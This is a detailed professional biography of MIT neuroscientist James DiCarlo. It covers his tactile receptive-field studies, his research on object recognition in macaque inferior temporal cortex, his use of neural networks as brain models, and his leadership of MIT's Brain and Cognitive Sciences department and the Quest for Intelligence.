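# James DiCarlo: A Professional Biography

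## Training in engineering, medicine and neuroscience, 1990 to 2002

James J. DiCarlo is an American neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how the brain recognizes objects by sight. He trained as a biomedical engineer and a physician, and his doctoral research was on the sense of touch. He told McCarthy, in *Making Sense of Sight*, that he was initially driven by the thought that people who understood how the brain computes should be able to build machines that compute in a similar way. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *James J. DiCarlo*, his team's main goal is to discover the brain mechanisms of human visual intelligence and reproduce them artificially. Neuroscientists know him for recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, and AI researchers know him for treating artificial neural networks as hypotheses about the brain.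 These networks are computer models of simple connected units that acquire their connection strengths through training.

### Neurons, receptive fields and the visual pathway

Neurons, the nerve cells of the brain, signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a fine electrode beside the cell can detect. The number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate. A sensory neuron changes its rate only in response to stimuli in a particular patch of skin or visual space. That patch, together with the pattern within it that raises or lowers the rate, is the neuron's receptive field. Physiologists call a stimulus's effect excitation where it raises the rate and inhibition where it lowers it.

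Researchers measure visual receptive fields in degrees of visual angle. In *Introduction to the Visual System, Part 1*, DiCarlo (2014) told students that two hands at arm's length cover about 10 degrees. The central 10 degrees of the visual field dominate the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognize objects by sight. Neurons early in the chain respond to small features such as edges, while those in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage, respond to complex shapes, including faces. Damage to IT cortex impairs recognition.

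Recognition is hard because an object casts a different image on the retina whenever its position, angle, distance or lighting changes. DiCarlo told the same students that monkeys are a good model for studying the problem because they tend to confuse the same objects that people confuse.

### Northwestern and Johns Hopkins

DiCarlo earned a bachelor's degree in biomedical engineering from Northwestern University in 1990, then an MD and a PhD from Johns Hopkins University, both in 1998, according to MIT News's 2012 announcement of his appointment as a department head. In a 2012 interview with MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech* ("DiCarlo to head BCS"), he recalled that as an undergraduate "I thought I was going to be a doctor," until he found a good research advisor and became absorbed in research. In GV's podcast episode *S4E6* (2023), he attributed his habit of asking how an understanding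 would be useful in the real world to his training as an engineer and doctor.

His mentors at Hopkins, Kenneth Johnson and Steven Hsiao, both studied touch. Johnson worked for several years at General Electric before he came to the university at 30, and he later directed its Krieger Mind/Brain Institute. Downer's obituary for the Society for Neuroscience, *Kenneth Johnson*, quotes a colleague who said he "revolutionized" the understanding of how the brain integrates information about touch. Hsiao studied how the brain perceives the shape, size and texture of objects. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Steven S. Hsiao*, he also looked for ways to build artificial limbs that would give amputees a sense of touch.

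### Mapping the fingertip in the brain

Area 3b is the part of primary somatosensory cortex that receives touch signals from the skin. Physiologists knew that a touch within a neuron's receptive field there could excite the neuron, inhibit it, or do both, but they had no good picture of how the excitation and inhibition were arranged on the skin. DiCarlo, Johnson and Hsiao published a study of this arrangement in 1998.

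They worked with three alert rhesus monkeys. During the recordings, each animal did a visual detection task, unrelated to touch, that kept it in a steady, wakeful state. The stimulus was a strip of plastic-like relief, 28 mm wide and 175 mm long, with 490 raised dots, each 0.4 mm high, at random positions. The researchers wrapped the strip around a drum and rolled it across a fingerpad at 40 mm per second, shifting the drum sideways by a fraction of a millimeter between passes. Over 14 minutes, the finger touched a great many random arrangements of dots, so the stimulus was not biased toward any one hypothesis about what the neuron would respond to. Electrodes in area 3b picked up the spikes, and a computer stored the drum's position at each one. The team repeated this for 330 neurons.

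To get from spikes to a map, they divided a square of skin 10 mm on a side into 625 small squares. They assumed that a dot on any square adds a fixed amount to the firing rate, or subtracts one:

$$r(t) = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{625} b_i\,x_i(t)$$

Here *r(t)* is the predicted firing rate at time *t*, *b₀* is a constant, and *xᵢ(t)* is the stimulus on square *i* at that time. The weight *bᵢ* is positive where touch excites the neuron, negative where touch inhibits it, and zero where touch has no effect. The 625 weights, laid out on the grid, are the receptive field.

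An invented example with three patches of skin, A, B and C, shows how the weights can be calculated from the data. For each patch, *x* is 1 if a dot presses on it and 0 if none does. With no dots the neuron fires 10 spikes per second, so *b₀* is 10. Dots on A and B together give 22 spikes per second, dots on A and C give 30, and dots on B and C give 2. Subtracting the 10 shows that the weights of A and B add up to 12, those of A and C to 20, and those of B and C to −8. The only solution is +20 for A, −8 for B and 0 for C, so each patch's weight can be found without pressing on that patch alone. The real problem had 626 unknowns and about 20,000 noisy measurements per neuron, so the researchers used regression, which finds the weights that minimize the total squared error.

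The method needed two corrections. Any random pattern of finite size contains accidental regularities, which would appear in the map if it were a plain average of the dots under the finger at each spike. The regression removes them. The second correction was needed because a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. If B's weight in the example had been −15, the predicted rate for a dot on B alone would have been −5 spikes per second. The neuron would not fire at all, and a naive fit would underestimate the inhibition. DiCarlo and his colleagues therefore left long periods without spikes out of the fit.

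Of the 330 neurons, 247 gave highly repeatable maps. Most had a single central region of excitation, about 14 square millimeters on average, with inhibition beside or around it. Such a neuron fires most when raised features touch the excitatory center but not the inhibitory regions, so different neurons respond best to clusters of dots slanting in different directions. A summary of one of Johnson's grants, reproduced on Neurotree, calls this the first picture of receptive field organization in the area.

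The linear model behind the 1998 maps accounted for only 10 to 75 percent of the explainable variation in a neuron's response, depending on the neuron. DiCarlo and Johnson chose not to add nonlinear terms because they are hard to interpret. The grid also covered only one square centimeter of one finger. In *Multi-finger receptive field properties in primary somatosensory cortex*, Trzcinski, Hsiao and colleagues (2023) examined how neurons in area 3b combine input from several fingers, and argued against the leading view that the area mainly encodes touch on individual digits. The 1998 maps do not contradict that argument, but some may show only part of a wider field, since a drum on one fingerpad cannot reveal input from the next finger.

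### Changing the speed and direction of the scan

If a neuron responds 15 milliseconds after a dot touches the skin, the dot has moved by then, and the analysis puts the excitation in the wrong place. The error equals the delay multiplied by the dot's speed, so it is about 0.3 mm at 20 mm per second and 1.2 mm at 80 mm per second. DiCarlo and Johnson scanned the dots across the receptive fields of 84 neurons at 20, 40 and 80 mm per second, and calculated the delays from the shifts in the maps.

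The arrangement of excitation and inhibition on the skin hardly changed with speed, although both grew stronger and average firing rose from 20 to 28 spikes per second between the lowest speed and the highest. This is consistent with human perception, which loses little spatial acuity over the same range of speeds. The shifts implied delays of 15.5 milliseconds for excitation and 11.4 for inhibition, a difference that was not statistically significant.

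Taken alone, that result implied that excitation and inhibition arrive together. But other researchers had measured inhibition in this part of the brain arriving 10 to 20 milliseconds after excitation, and DiCarlo and Johnson's own unpublished recordings also suggested a delay. They proposed a simple model to reconcile these findings, in which one patch of skin excites a neuron and inhibits it 20 milliseconds later. On the map, the two regions overlap and largely cancel, leaving a strip of excitation on one side and a strip of inhibition on the other. The distance between the strips depends on the width of the patch and hardly at all on the delay, so changing the speed does not move them apart.

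Some of the trailing inhibition may arise in the finger, before signals reach the brain. When DiCarlo and Johnson recorded from nerve fibers in the finger, all 11 of the slowly adapting fibers they tested (fibers that keep firing under steady pressure) responded less to a dot that closely followed another. They suggested that this was probably because the skin hangs between the two dots, so the second dot dents it less sharply.

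Scanning a pattern across the skin in different directions can separate early inhibition from late. Late inhibition appears behind the excitation on the map whichever way the pattern moves, whereas inhibition without a delay stays on the same patch of skin. In a study of 62 neurons published in 2000, DiCarlo and Johnson varied the scanning direction and arrived at a model with three components: a brief central excitation, a brief inhibition next to it at nearly the same time, and a delayed inhibition that overlaps the excitation.

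### Baylor and the move to vision

According to an MIT News announcement, DiCarlo spent a year after his doctorates as a postdoctoral researcher at Johns Hopkins's Krieger Mind/Brain Institute, then went to Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. The McGovern Institute's profile *James DiCarlo* places him at Baylor for all of 1998 to 2002. The announcement is more detailed and probably more accurate, in which case the profile's Baylor dates include the year at Hopkins. Purdue University's *James DiCarlo* describes his Baylor training as primate visual neurophysiology. His mentor there was John Maunsell.

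DiCarlo's old and new subjects, touch and vision, are alike in some ways. Skin and retina are both sheets of receptors, and *Shape Invariant Coding of Motion Direction in Somatosensory Cortex*, a later paper on touch, cites evidence that the early stages of both senses break a stimulus down into local oriented contours. Vision researchers also had a rough theory of the whole visual pathway. In the 1960s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had suggested a hierarchy that runs from edges to whole objects. Kunihiko Fukushima built a computer model of this idea, the neocognitron, which alternates between detecting a feature at each location and pooling over neighboring locations, so that the feature's exact location matters less at each stage. DiCarlo later said in the interview with GV that this kind of machine "felt right to me in terms of the biology," but that the details were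 missing.

Judging from the published procedures, he seems to have brought his working methods from Hopkins to Baylor. At Baylor, as at Hopkins, he recorded from alert animals performing a task and controlled the stimulus precisely. He kept data even from neurons that barely responded, in case longer observation revealed something. He coated electrodes with fluorescent dye to find the recording sites afterward, a technique he had published in 1996. He again compared the responses with a quantitative model, although he did not repeat the regression at Baylor.

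DiCarlo and Maunsell first asked whether findings from laboratory recordings apply to ordinary vision. In most experiments on IT cortex, the monkey held its gaze still while pictures appeared, but primates normally move their eyes several times a second. DiCarlo and Maunsell developed a way to place a shape on a chosen spot of the retina, to within about a tenth of a degree, even while the monkey looked around freely. They could then compare neuronal responses to nearly identical retinal images with and without free eye movements. In their 2000 paper, they reported that free viewing left nearly 90 percent of neuronal responses unaffected.

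DiCarlo's later teaching slides, on MIT OpenCourseWare, list eye movements among the challenges that natural vision poses for the standard account, with the comment "Not much to worry about here." A far larger data set has since supported this view. *Feature-selective responses in macaque visual cortex follow eye movements during natural vision* covers 13 monkeys and 4.6 million fixations, and shows that neurons responded to whatever was in their receptive fields at each moment, with no sign that they accumulated information over successive glances.

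Earlier measurements had put the receptive fields of neurons in the front part of IT cortex at 10 to 30 degrees across, so shifting an object by 1.5 degrees, or about 1.6 cm on a screen 62 cm away, should make almost no difference to their responses. In *Anterior Inferotemporal Neurons of Monkeys Engaged in Object Recognition...*, DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003) first tried to confirm this but could not.

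They trained two monkeys to identify small outline shapes, about 0.6 degrees wide, with four target shapes for each animal. The monkey first looked at a point in the middle of the screen. After 300 milliseconds, a shape appeared at the center of gaze or 1.5 degrees to the left or right of it, and the monkey indicated which shape it was by looking toward one of four corners. The computer removed the shape as soon as the eyes left the starting point, so the animal never saw it from a second position. The monkeys were right 94 and 88 percent of the time when the shape appeared at the center, and only slightly less often when it appeared to the side. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

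DiCarlo and Maunsell recorded 220 neurons, of which 146 responded to at least one shape in at least one position. For each of these, they compared the responses to its most effective shape at the best and worst of three positions. The median fall was about 60 percent, and 52 percent of the neurons gave no detectable response at one or more positions. To estimate the fall that earlier work would predict, they simulated 10,000 neurons with receptive fields of the sizes reported in the most thorough earlier study. The median fall in the simulation was 18 percent. Among the 54 recorded neurons that distinguished between shapes, and so were best suited to recognition, the median fall was 73 percent.

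The strongest form of the hypothesis about IT cortex was that its neurons respond to an object's identity regardless of its position. The monkeys recognized shapes regardless of position, but most of their neurons were sensitive to it, so a typical neuron alone could hardly have produced the animals' tolerance. Many neurons together could have produced it, with some covering the center of gaze and others the side. This is easier to believe because 24 of the 25 neurons that still distinguished between shapes at their second-best position kept the same best and worst shapes. But DiCarlo and Maunsell wrote that nobody yet knew whether or how such relative tolerance supports recognition.

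They ruled out several explanations, among them eye movements and the fine detail of the shapes. For 17 neurons they also tested positions out to 4.5 degrees on either side, in case the real center of the receptive field lay farther out, and found no stronger responses there. Any of three other features of the experiment might still have increased the neurons' sensitivity to position: the shapes were tiny, the monkeys had practiced for months with targets at the same few positions, and rows of distracting shapes had surrounded the target in some blocks of trials. The experiment used only two monkeys and five shapes, so it shows that IT neurons can be this sensitive to position but not how often they are. By the time the paper appeared, in June 2003, DiCarlo had moved to MIT, where his laboratory went on to study how visual experience affects IT neurons.

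## The MIT laboratory and its collaborators, from 2002

DiCarlo joined MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research in 2002. His new laboratory studied how a primate recognizes an object in a single glimpse. A glimpse lasts about 200 milliseconds, roughly the time the eyes rest on one spot before jumping to the next.

In a 2012 review, *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Davide Zoccolan and Nicole Rust narrowed this to a problem they called core object recognition. It covers images shown in the central 10 degrees of the visual field for less than 200 milliseconds. Kar and DiCarlo (2023), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, explain that these limits were chosen because people distinguish shapes best at the center of gaze and already recognize objects very accurately after such short exposures. The problem excludes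 the planning of eye movements. In most of the experiments, the viewer does not know beforehand which of eight or more objects to expect.

The time limit allows only a few steps of processing. Neurons in V1, the first cortical stage of the stream, respond about 50 milliseconds after an image appears and have receptive fields about 1 degree across. These figures rise to 60 milliseconds and 2 degrees in the next area, V2, then 70 milliseconds and 4 degrees in V4, and 90 milliseconds and 10 degrees in IT cortex.

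### Untangling

In 2007 DiCarlo and his doctoral student David Cox published a geometrical account of why recognition is hard. The account is also the first chapter of Cox's thesis, *Reverse Engineering Object Recognition* (Cox, 2007).

About a million nerve cells carry the eye's output to the brain. If each cell's firing rate is one coordinate, a single image of a face is a point in a space with a million dimensions, and the point moves when the face turns. All the images that a face can produce form a continuous curved surface called a manifold, and each face has its own.

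Telling the two faces apart requires a neuron further along that fires for one and not the other. A simple neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and fires if the total passes a threshold. Geometrically, it cuts the space in two with a flat plane. No flat plane can separate the manifolds at the retina, because they wrap around each other like two sheets of paper crumpled together. Cox and DiCarlo called this tangling. They illustrated it with 120-by-120-pixel images of two faces that varied mildly in pose, position, size and lighting. The manifolds remained tangled even along the three axes that best separated the faces.

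On this account, the ventral visual stream untangles the manifolds stage by stage until a flat plane can separate them in IT cortex. This can work even if each neuron's response changes with position. In an invented example, neuron P fires 20 spikes per second for a star at the center of gaze and 8 for a star off to the side. For a square, it fires 10 and 4. Neuron Q fires 10 and 4 for the star, and 20 and 8 for the square. Both neurons lose 60 percent of their response at the side, about the median fall that DiCarlo and Maunsell had measured at Baylor. But P's rate minus Q's is +10 and +4 for the star, and −10 and −4 for the square, so a neuron that receives both signals can distinguish the shapes at either position.

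The account describes the form a solution should take but offers only speculation about the operations that produce it. Cox acknowledged in his preface that no existing model could predict the responses of IT neurons. In the last chapter, written with Nicolas Pinto, he argued that the standard image collections for evaluating computer vision did not test the truly difficult parts of the problem. The laboratory's later experiments used images that varied much more.

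### Reading objects from IT cortex

The main evidence that IT cortex holds objects in an untangled form came from an experiment by Hung, Kreiman, DiCarlo and Tomaso Poggio, who works on the theory of learning and vision at MIT. They published it in *Science* in 2005 as *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*. The figures below come from *Ultra-fast Object Recognition from Few Spikes*, an MIT memo in which they had described the work that July.

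Monkeys held their gaze still while grayscale pictures appeared, five a second. The 77 pictures fell into eight groups: foods, toys, monkey faces, human faces, vehicles, body parts, cats and dogs, and box outlines. According to slides from a talk by Kreiman, Hung and colleagues, *Latency, duration and codes for objects in inferior temporal cortex*, Hung and DiCarlo made the recordings and showed each picture 10 to 20 times. They recorded from more than 300 sites in IT cortex, one after another, then combined the data as if they had recorded from all of them at once.

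The researchers then trained a classifier, a statistical procedure that does roughly what a neuron receiving signals from IT cortex could do. For each group of pictures, it multiplies the spike count at every site by a weight, adds up the results, and selects the group with the highest total. They tested it on presentations that were not used in training. With 128 randomly chosen sites, it selected the right group 86 percent of the time (chance was 12.5 percent). It identified the exact picture from among 77 with 58 percent accuracy (chance was 1.3 percent).

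The classifier identified the right group 70 percent of the time using activity from 256 sites in a window of only 12.5 milliseconds. Sites produced an average of 0.18 spikes in such a window, so most produced none.

Hung and colleagues also trained the classifier on pictures at one position and size and tested it at others. Accuracy fell by less than 10 percent. This largely answered a question DiCarlo and Maunsell had left open in 2003, whether a population of position-sensitive neurons could support recognition regardless of position. The tolerance extended to objects the monkeys had never seen, although that comparison used only 13 sites. The same neurons also carried information about an object's position and size.

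Hung and colleagues pointed out that a classifier can show that information is available in a form neurons could use, but not that the brain uses it. Because they recorded the sites one at a time, they also could not account for fluctuations that neurons share. Later experiments addressed some of these limitations. The laboratory switched to electrode arrays that record from many sites at once, and other researchers found that disturbing activity in IT cortex changes how monkeys categorize objects.

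### Networks that recognize objects and predict neurons

By 2012 researchers could describe what IT cortex achieved but had no working model that produced similar activity from an image. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for one among convolutional networks, layered artificial neural networks that apply the same local filters across the whole image. They asked whether a network that recognizes objects well would also resemble the brain without being fitted to brain data.

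They recorded from 168 sites in IT cortex and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The animals saw 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, which varied widely in position, size and angle and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. To compare a network with a recording site, the researchers used regression, as DiCarlo had for the fingertip maps, but with the activity of the network's units in place of the dots on the skin. They kept the network fixed, fitted the regression weights on one set of images and tested the predictions on another. The score is the share of explainable variance that the model predicts. Explainable variance is the variation in a neuron's responses between images that remains after allowing for its random fluctuations from one showing to the next.

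The team first tested nearly 6,000 small networks, each with its own combination of 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the filters. The better a network recognized objects, the better it predicted IT responses. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with random settings and 0.78 among networks optimized for recognition. The best of these optimized networks predicted IT responses as well as networks optimized directly to predict them.

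The researchers then built a larger, four-layer network, using different objects and backgrounds from those in the images shown to the monkeys. It matched human accuracy, and its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The earlier models included HMAX, which Poggio had helped to develop. The layer below the top best matched V4, at 51.7 percent.

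Yamins and colleagues tested whether category information alone could predict neural responses as well as the network did. A hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels predicted IT responses less well than the network, and V4 responses hardly at all. Good recognition alone is therefore not enough to explain the network's match to the neural responses, and its layered structure must contribute too.

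Engineers soon built better networks. In December 2014, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues reported in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* that the new deep networks rivaled IT cortex on the same recognition problem. Predictions of how individual neurons respond have improved much less. In their 2023 review, Kar and DiCarlo estimated that these predictions still accounted for about 50 percent of the explainable variance.

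The early models lacked feedback. Their signals ran only forward, from the image to the answer, whereas the brain also has recurrent connections, which carry signals backward and sideways. The Simons Foundation's *Recurrent Connections Improve Neural Network Models of Vision* (2019) describes how Kohitij Kar and others in the laboratory collected images that monkeys and people recognized easily but a forward-only network did not. The monkeys and people took slightly longer to recognize these images. The network predicted the neurons' activity fairly well for the first 0.1 seconds of the response, then less well. Adding recurrent connections improved its later predictions, but so did adding layers, so a deeper network can partly substitute for feedback.

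### Images made to drive chosen neurons

A model can accurately predict a neuron's responses to ordinary photographs and still be wrong about unusual images. In a second 2019 study, Pouya Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images to push selected V4 neurons into chosen states.

The researchers first showed the same images to the animals and the network, and worked out which parts of the network corresponded to each of 5 to 40 neurons at a time. Then they ran the model in reverse, starting from the neural activity they wanted, to get an image that should produce it. These images looked like patches of repeating texture. According to the Simons Foundation, they made neurons fire 39 percent faster than the highest rate that regular images had produced. The researchers also tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbors quiet, which is harder, and largely succeeded for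 most of the neurons they tested.

Aaron Batista, a bioengineer at the University of Pittsburgh who took no part in the work, told MIT News that it was "perhaps the strongest validation so far" of using such networks to understand real ones. The article, *Putting vision models to the test*, also reported the model's accuracy at predicting responses, which was nearly 90 percent for natural images but only about 54 percent for synthetic ones, even though the model could find synthetic images that worked.

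### Learning new objects

All these models described an adult visual system that does not change. DiCarlo's working assumption had been that when an adult learns a new object, most of the change happens beyond the visual system. "You wouldn't want your whole visual system to become an elephant detector," he said in the McGovern Institute's *How visual learning happens in the brain* (2026). The evidence for this was that classifiers can pick out objects from IT activity in monkeys that have never learned those objects, so learning might require only a new way of reading that activity. But other experiments had found changes in IT cortex after training.

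In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2026), Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar compared three trained macaques with three untrained ones. The trained animals had learned to identify eight objects, including an elephant, a chair and a plane. An image appeared on a touch screen for 100 milliseconds, followed by pictures of two objects, and the monkey had to touch the one it had just seen. It got a drink if it chose correctly and had to wait three seconds if it didn't. Across 800 training images, in which the objects varied in position, size, angle and background, the monkeys' sensitivity (*d′*, which is zero for guessing) rose from 0.50 to 2.82. They also did well on 640 new images.

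The researchers then recorded from IT cortex in both groups while the animals simply looked at the images. They compared equal numbers of sites, 159 from each group, and found three differences:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly a typical site distinguished between objects | 0.029 | 0.048 | 63% |
| How closely activity across sites grouped images by object | 0.079 | 0.112 | 41% |
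| How well a classifier identified the objects (*d′*) | 2.70 | 3.31 | 23% |

The overall pattern of activity was similar in the two groups, and activity from the untrained animals contained enough information to match the trained monkeys' performance. Training made that information easier to extract, so a classifier needed fewer sites. It raised *d′* in IT cortex by about 0.6, but raised the monkeys' own *d′* by 2.3. Most of the learning must therefore have happened elsewhere, probably in areas that receive signals from IT cortex.

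The study is weakened by the fact that the researchers did not record from the same animals before and after training. With three monkeys in each group, differences between individuals could look like effects of learning. The effect of training remained significant in statistical tests that allowed for such differences, although only narrowly for the second measure (*p* = 0.041). On ten objects that neither group had learned, the trained monkey had no significant advantage. This suggests that the effect was specific to the learned objects, but the comparison included only one monkey from each group.

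Independent work supports the general finding. In *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded from two monkeys learning a categorization task. Neurons in TE, the front part of IT cortex, became more selective for the categories as learning progressed.

To see whether a network would change in the same way, Sörensen and colleagues used 11 existing networks as stand-ins for untrained monkeys. They had identified which layer of each network best matched IT cortex. They then trained the networks on the monkeys' 800 images by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every connection strength slightly to reduce the error. Different starting networks and training settings gave 660 trained versions, of which 208 performed about as well as the monkeys. In 59 of those 208, the IT layer changed by about as much as IT cortex on all three measures.

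The first measure was not very hard to match, because its range of plausible values was wide and 80 percent of the 208 networks fell within it. A better test was whether the 59 networks also matched changes not used to select them. Training had made an object's position and size easier to read from IT cortex, even though the monkeys were not rewarded for noticing either. It had no clear effect on information about the object's rotation. The 59 networks reproduced this pattern better than the rest. However, those data came from the same six monkeys, so the networks have yet to predict the outcome of a new experiment.

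Sörensen and colleagues treat the result as a description of how a layered system should change to improve at a task. It does not mean that the brain uses gradient descent, which relies on information that a single synapse probably lacks. In one attempt at more realism, they gave networks feedback on just two objects at a time, as the monkeys had received. These networks' errors were less like the monkeys' than the errors of networks that received feedback on all eight objects.

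### Collaborators and former members

Much of this work depended on people with skills that DiCarlo had not learned in his training. Poggio brought a background in learning theory to the 2005 readout study, which Hung and Kreiman led together. Nancy Kanwisher, a colleague at the McGovern Institute known for her studies of how the human brain responds to faces, worked with DiCarlo on the layout of IT cortex. According to the institute, they showed that it contains clusters of neurons that respond to similar types of objects. Kanwisher and Maunsell also sat on Cox's thesis committee.

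Kar, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory in 2019, is now an assistant professor at York University in Toronto, according to York University's *Learning to identify new objects reshapes parts of the brain, research finds* (2026). Lynn Sörensen, the first author of the 2026 study, is a postdoctoral fellow at the McGovern Institute and an affiliate of Kar's laboratory. Several earlier members went on to lead their own groups, including Rust at the University of Pennsylvania, Yamins at Stanford and Zoccolan at the International School for Advanced Studies in Trieste.

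## Leading the department and the Quest, and honors

DiCarlo became head of MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences (BCS) on March 1, 2012, while still an associate professor. The only source for his tenure date, 2009, is a weak one, ScholarLink's *Dr. James Dicarlo*, a profile on a website for graduate-school applicants. As head, he succeeded Mriganka Sur, who had led the department since 1997 and left to direct MIT's new Simons Center for the Social Brain. MIT News reported that DiCarlo's term was five years, but he stayed for nine. In September 2016, MIT appointed him to the Peter de Florez professorship, according to MIT News' *Eight School of Science faculty appointed to named professorships*. He stepped down as head in spring 2021 to direct the MIT Quest for Intelligence (the Quest), a research initiative that draws on departments across the university.

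### The case for one department

In his 2012 interview with The Tech, DiCarlo explained why molecular, systems, computational and cognitive research belonged together. He compared the brain to a computer, an analogy he admitted was "a little tired." He said that although people built computers, nobody can explain how one works from top to bottom. Some specialists understand software and user interfaces, others circuit boards, and others transistors. He thought understanding the brain required a similar range of specialists. Cognitive scientists would study what the mind does, systems neuroscientists the circuits that do it, and molecular neuroscientists the cells that make up the circuits. Computational neuroscientists would "glue those levels together."

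The analogy is a good reason to employ all these specialists, but they could still work in separate departments. DiCarlo argued for a single department on the grounds that researchers may think they have little to talk about until someone brings them together. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists work in different buildings at most universities, but at MIT they share Building 46 with the McGovern Institute and the Picower Institute for Learning and Memory. DiCarlo had already benefited from this kind of mixing in the readout experiment with Poggio.

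He told the newspaper that BCS should put basic science first, because nobody can predict which discoveries will prove useful. He described the possible applications of his own research as "more dreams and hopes than a guide for what experiment to do next."

His practical goals were to improve teaching and build a sense of community. He said that the department's courses did not build on one another and that its undergraduates went in roughly equal numbers to medical school, graduate school and industry. He wanted all students to start with quantitative foundation courses that would help them in the advanced ones.

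### Nine years as department head

Nearly all the figures on what followed come from MIT's own publications, and several come from the MIT School of Science's announcement of his next job, *James DiCarlo named director of the MIT Quest for Intelligence*. The figures are more useful as counts than as evidence of how well he led.

By that account, BCS hired roughly a quarter of its 2021 faculty while DiCarlo was head, but the department did not grow. In 2012 he had put the number of primary faculty at nearly 40, after it grew by almost half in a decade under Sur. MIT's *Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2021) puts it at 36. Unless the two counts used different definitions, the new faculty replaced others who had left.

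The bigger change was the department's growing emphasis on computation. In 2018 the department set up CompCore, a computing support group led by faculty members Ila Fiete and Josh McDermott. It also began hiring jointly with the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, which MIT had launched in 2019 to connect computing with other fields. The first joint appointee, Guangyu Robert Yang, compares artificial neural networks with the brain. DiCarlo developed and led a small graduate training program in computational neuroscience, with money from the National Institutes of Health. The program partly funded 13 graduate places in 2019–20 and six the following year.

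DiCarlo and Michale Fee, the associate head for education, rebuilt the whole curriculum of Course 9, MIT's brain and cognitive sciences major. BCS and the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science then created a joint major in computation and cognition, Course 6-9. It took its first students in fall 2019 and had more than 100 majors in its second year. That fits the department's survey-based forecast of about 50 new students a year, according to MIT's *Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2020).

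The first graduation figures suggest that some of those students would otherwise have chosen Course 9. In 2020, 26 students graduated in Course 9 and three in Course 6-9. A year later, 16 graduated in Course 9 and 14 in Course 6-9, so the total rose only from 29 to 30. Two graduating classes are too few to establish a trend, and most of the 100 majors had not yet graduated.

DiCarlo's role in these changes is hard to separate from his colleagues' work. The School of Science's announcement credits him and Fee jointly for the curriculum, while MIT News' *Michale Fee appointed head of the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* credits Fee with overseeing both the new curriculum and the joint major. DiCarlo attributed the department's progress to partnerships with Li-Huei Tsai, who directed the Picower Institute, and Robert Desimone, who directed the McGovern Institute, and to dozens of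 faculty and staff. Rebecca Saxe worked on graduate student mentoring, and Mark Bear worked on standards for postdoctoral salaries and benefits. MIT says other departments have used both efforts as models.

His last full year as head was 2020. He sat on the committee that oversaw the shutdown of MIT's laboratories in March, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and their gradual reopening from June. After a police officer killed George Floyd in May, the leaders of BCS and Building 46 sent a message to everyone in the building. The Gradvocates, a group of graduate students, raised concerns about the message and pressed for a stronger response with a plan of action. The leaders held a public meeting in early June and committed money and staff time to recruitment and inclusion. In November, Laura Schulz became an associate head with responsibility for that work.

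DiCarlo announced in December 2020 that he would step down. Fee succeeded him on May 1, 2021, on the recommendation of a search committee that included students, postdocs and staff for the first time in the department's history.

### Origins of the Quest

The Quest grew out of an earlier attempt to study brains and machines together. In 2011 MIT's provost, Rafael Reif, sponsored a small "Intelligence Initiative." Two years later the National Science Foundation agreed to fund its successor, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, which Poggio directed. In 2017 MIT set up a laboratory with IBM that added industrial money and an interest in applications.

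MIT launched the new initiative in March 2018 as the MIT Intelligence Quest, or MIT IQ. Kenneth Manning, a professor who taught about the misuse of IQ tests to support claims of racial inferiority, had objected to the name at a faculty meeting in February. The organizers considered dropping only the abbreviation but expected people to keep using it. In June they changed the name to the MIT Quest for Intelligence, according to The Tech's *MIT Intelligence Quest initiative renamed MIT Quest for Intelligence*. In the email announcing the change, the provost also named Antonio Torralba, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science, as the first director.

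Accounts of when DiCarlo took over the Quest differ slightly. In its history, the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence places his selection after January 2020, when the Quest joined the College of Computing and Torralba left to head a new academic unit there. But MIT did not announce DiCarlo as director until January 2021. The accounts differ because he was already one of several leaders. The department's 2020 report lists him as a co-director, and the Quest's report for 2020–21, MIT (2021), describes him as its former "scientific lead." A reorganization in January 2021 made him director, with Aude Oliva in charge of relations with companies and Nicholas Roy in charge of systems engineering.

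### Missions and platforms

Under DiCarlo, the Quest organized its research around "missions," long-term projects that each bring scientists and engineers together on one kind of intelligence. In February 2021 it asked MIT researchers for ideas. It received 31 proposals and committed $2.6 million to ten of them for a trial year, four as missions and six as smaller projects.

Two of those four missions are still active. One studies how infants and young children learn so much from so few examples. The other, on embodied intelligence, studies how people and robots use what they see to act on the world. The Quest ended the third, on decision-making by groups, in December 2024, and it lists the fourth, on computer hardware modeled on the brain, among its past missions. It later added missions on language and on perception, followed by one on social intelligence in 2026. By November of that year,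 the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence listed five missions.

DiCarlo leads the perception mission with Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, and Vikash Mansinghka, who works on probabilistic computing. The MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President year ended June 30, 2025* (2025) lists three conditions that the mission's models should meet. They should learn from as little data as people do and handle unfamiliar scenes as well as people do. Their internal parts should match recordings from the brain. They should also work by inference in a generative model, a description of how objects, light and a camera produce an image. Such a program works backward from the image to the scenes most likely to have caused it.

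Only the condition that the model's internal parts match brain recordings comes directly from DiCarlo's earlier work. The networks in his laboratory's 2014 study contained no explicit description of light or solid shape. The mission therefore commits him to looking for a model that combines two rather different traditions. Nobody has yet built one that meets all three conditions.

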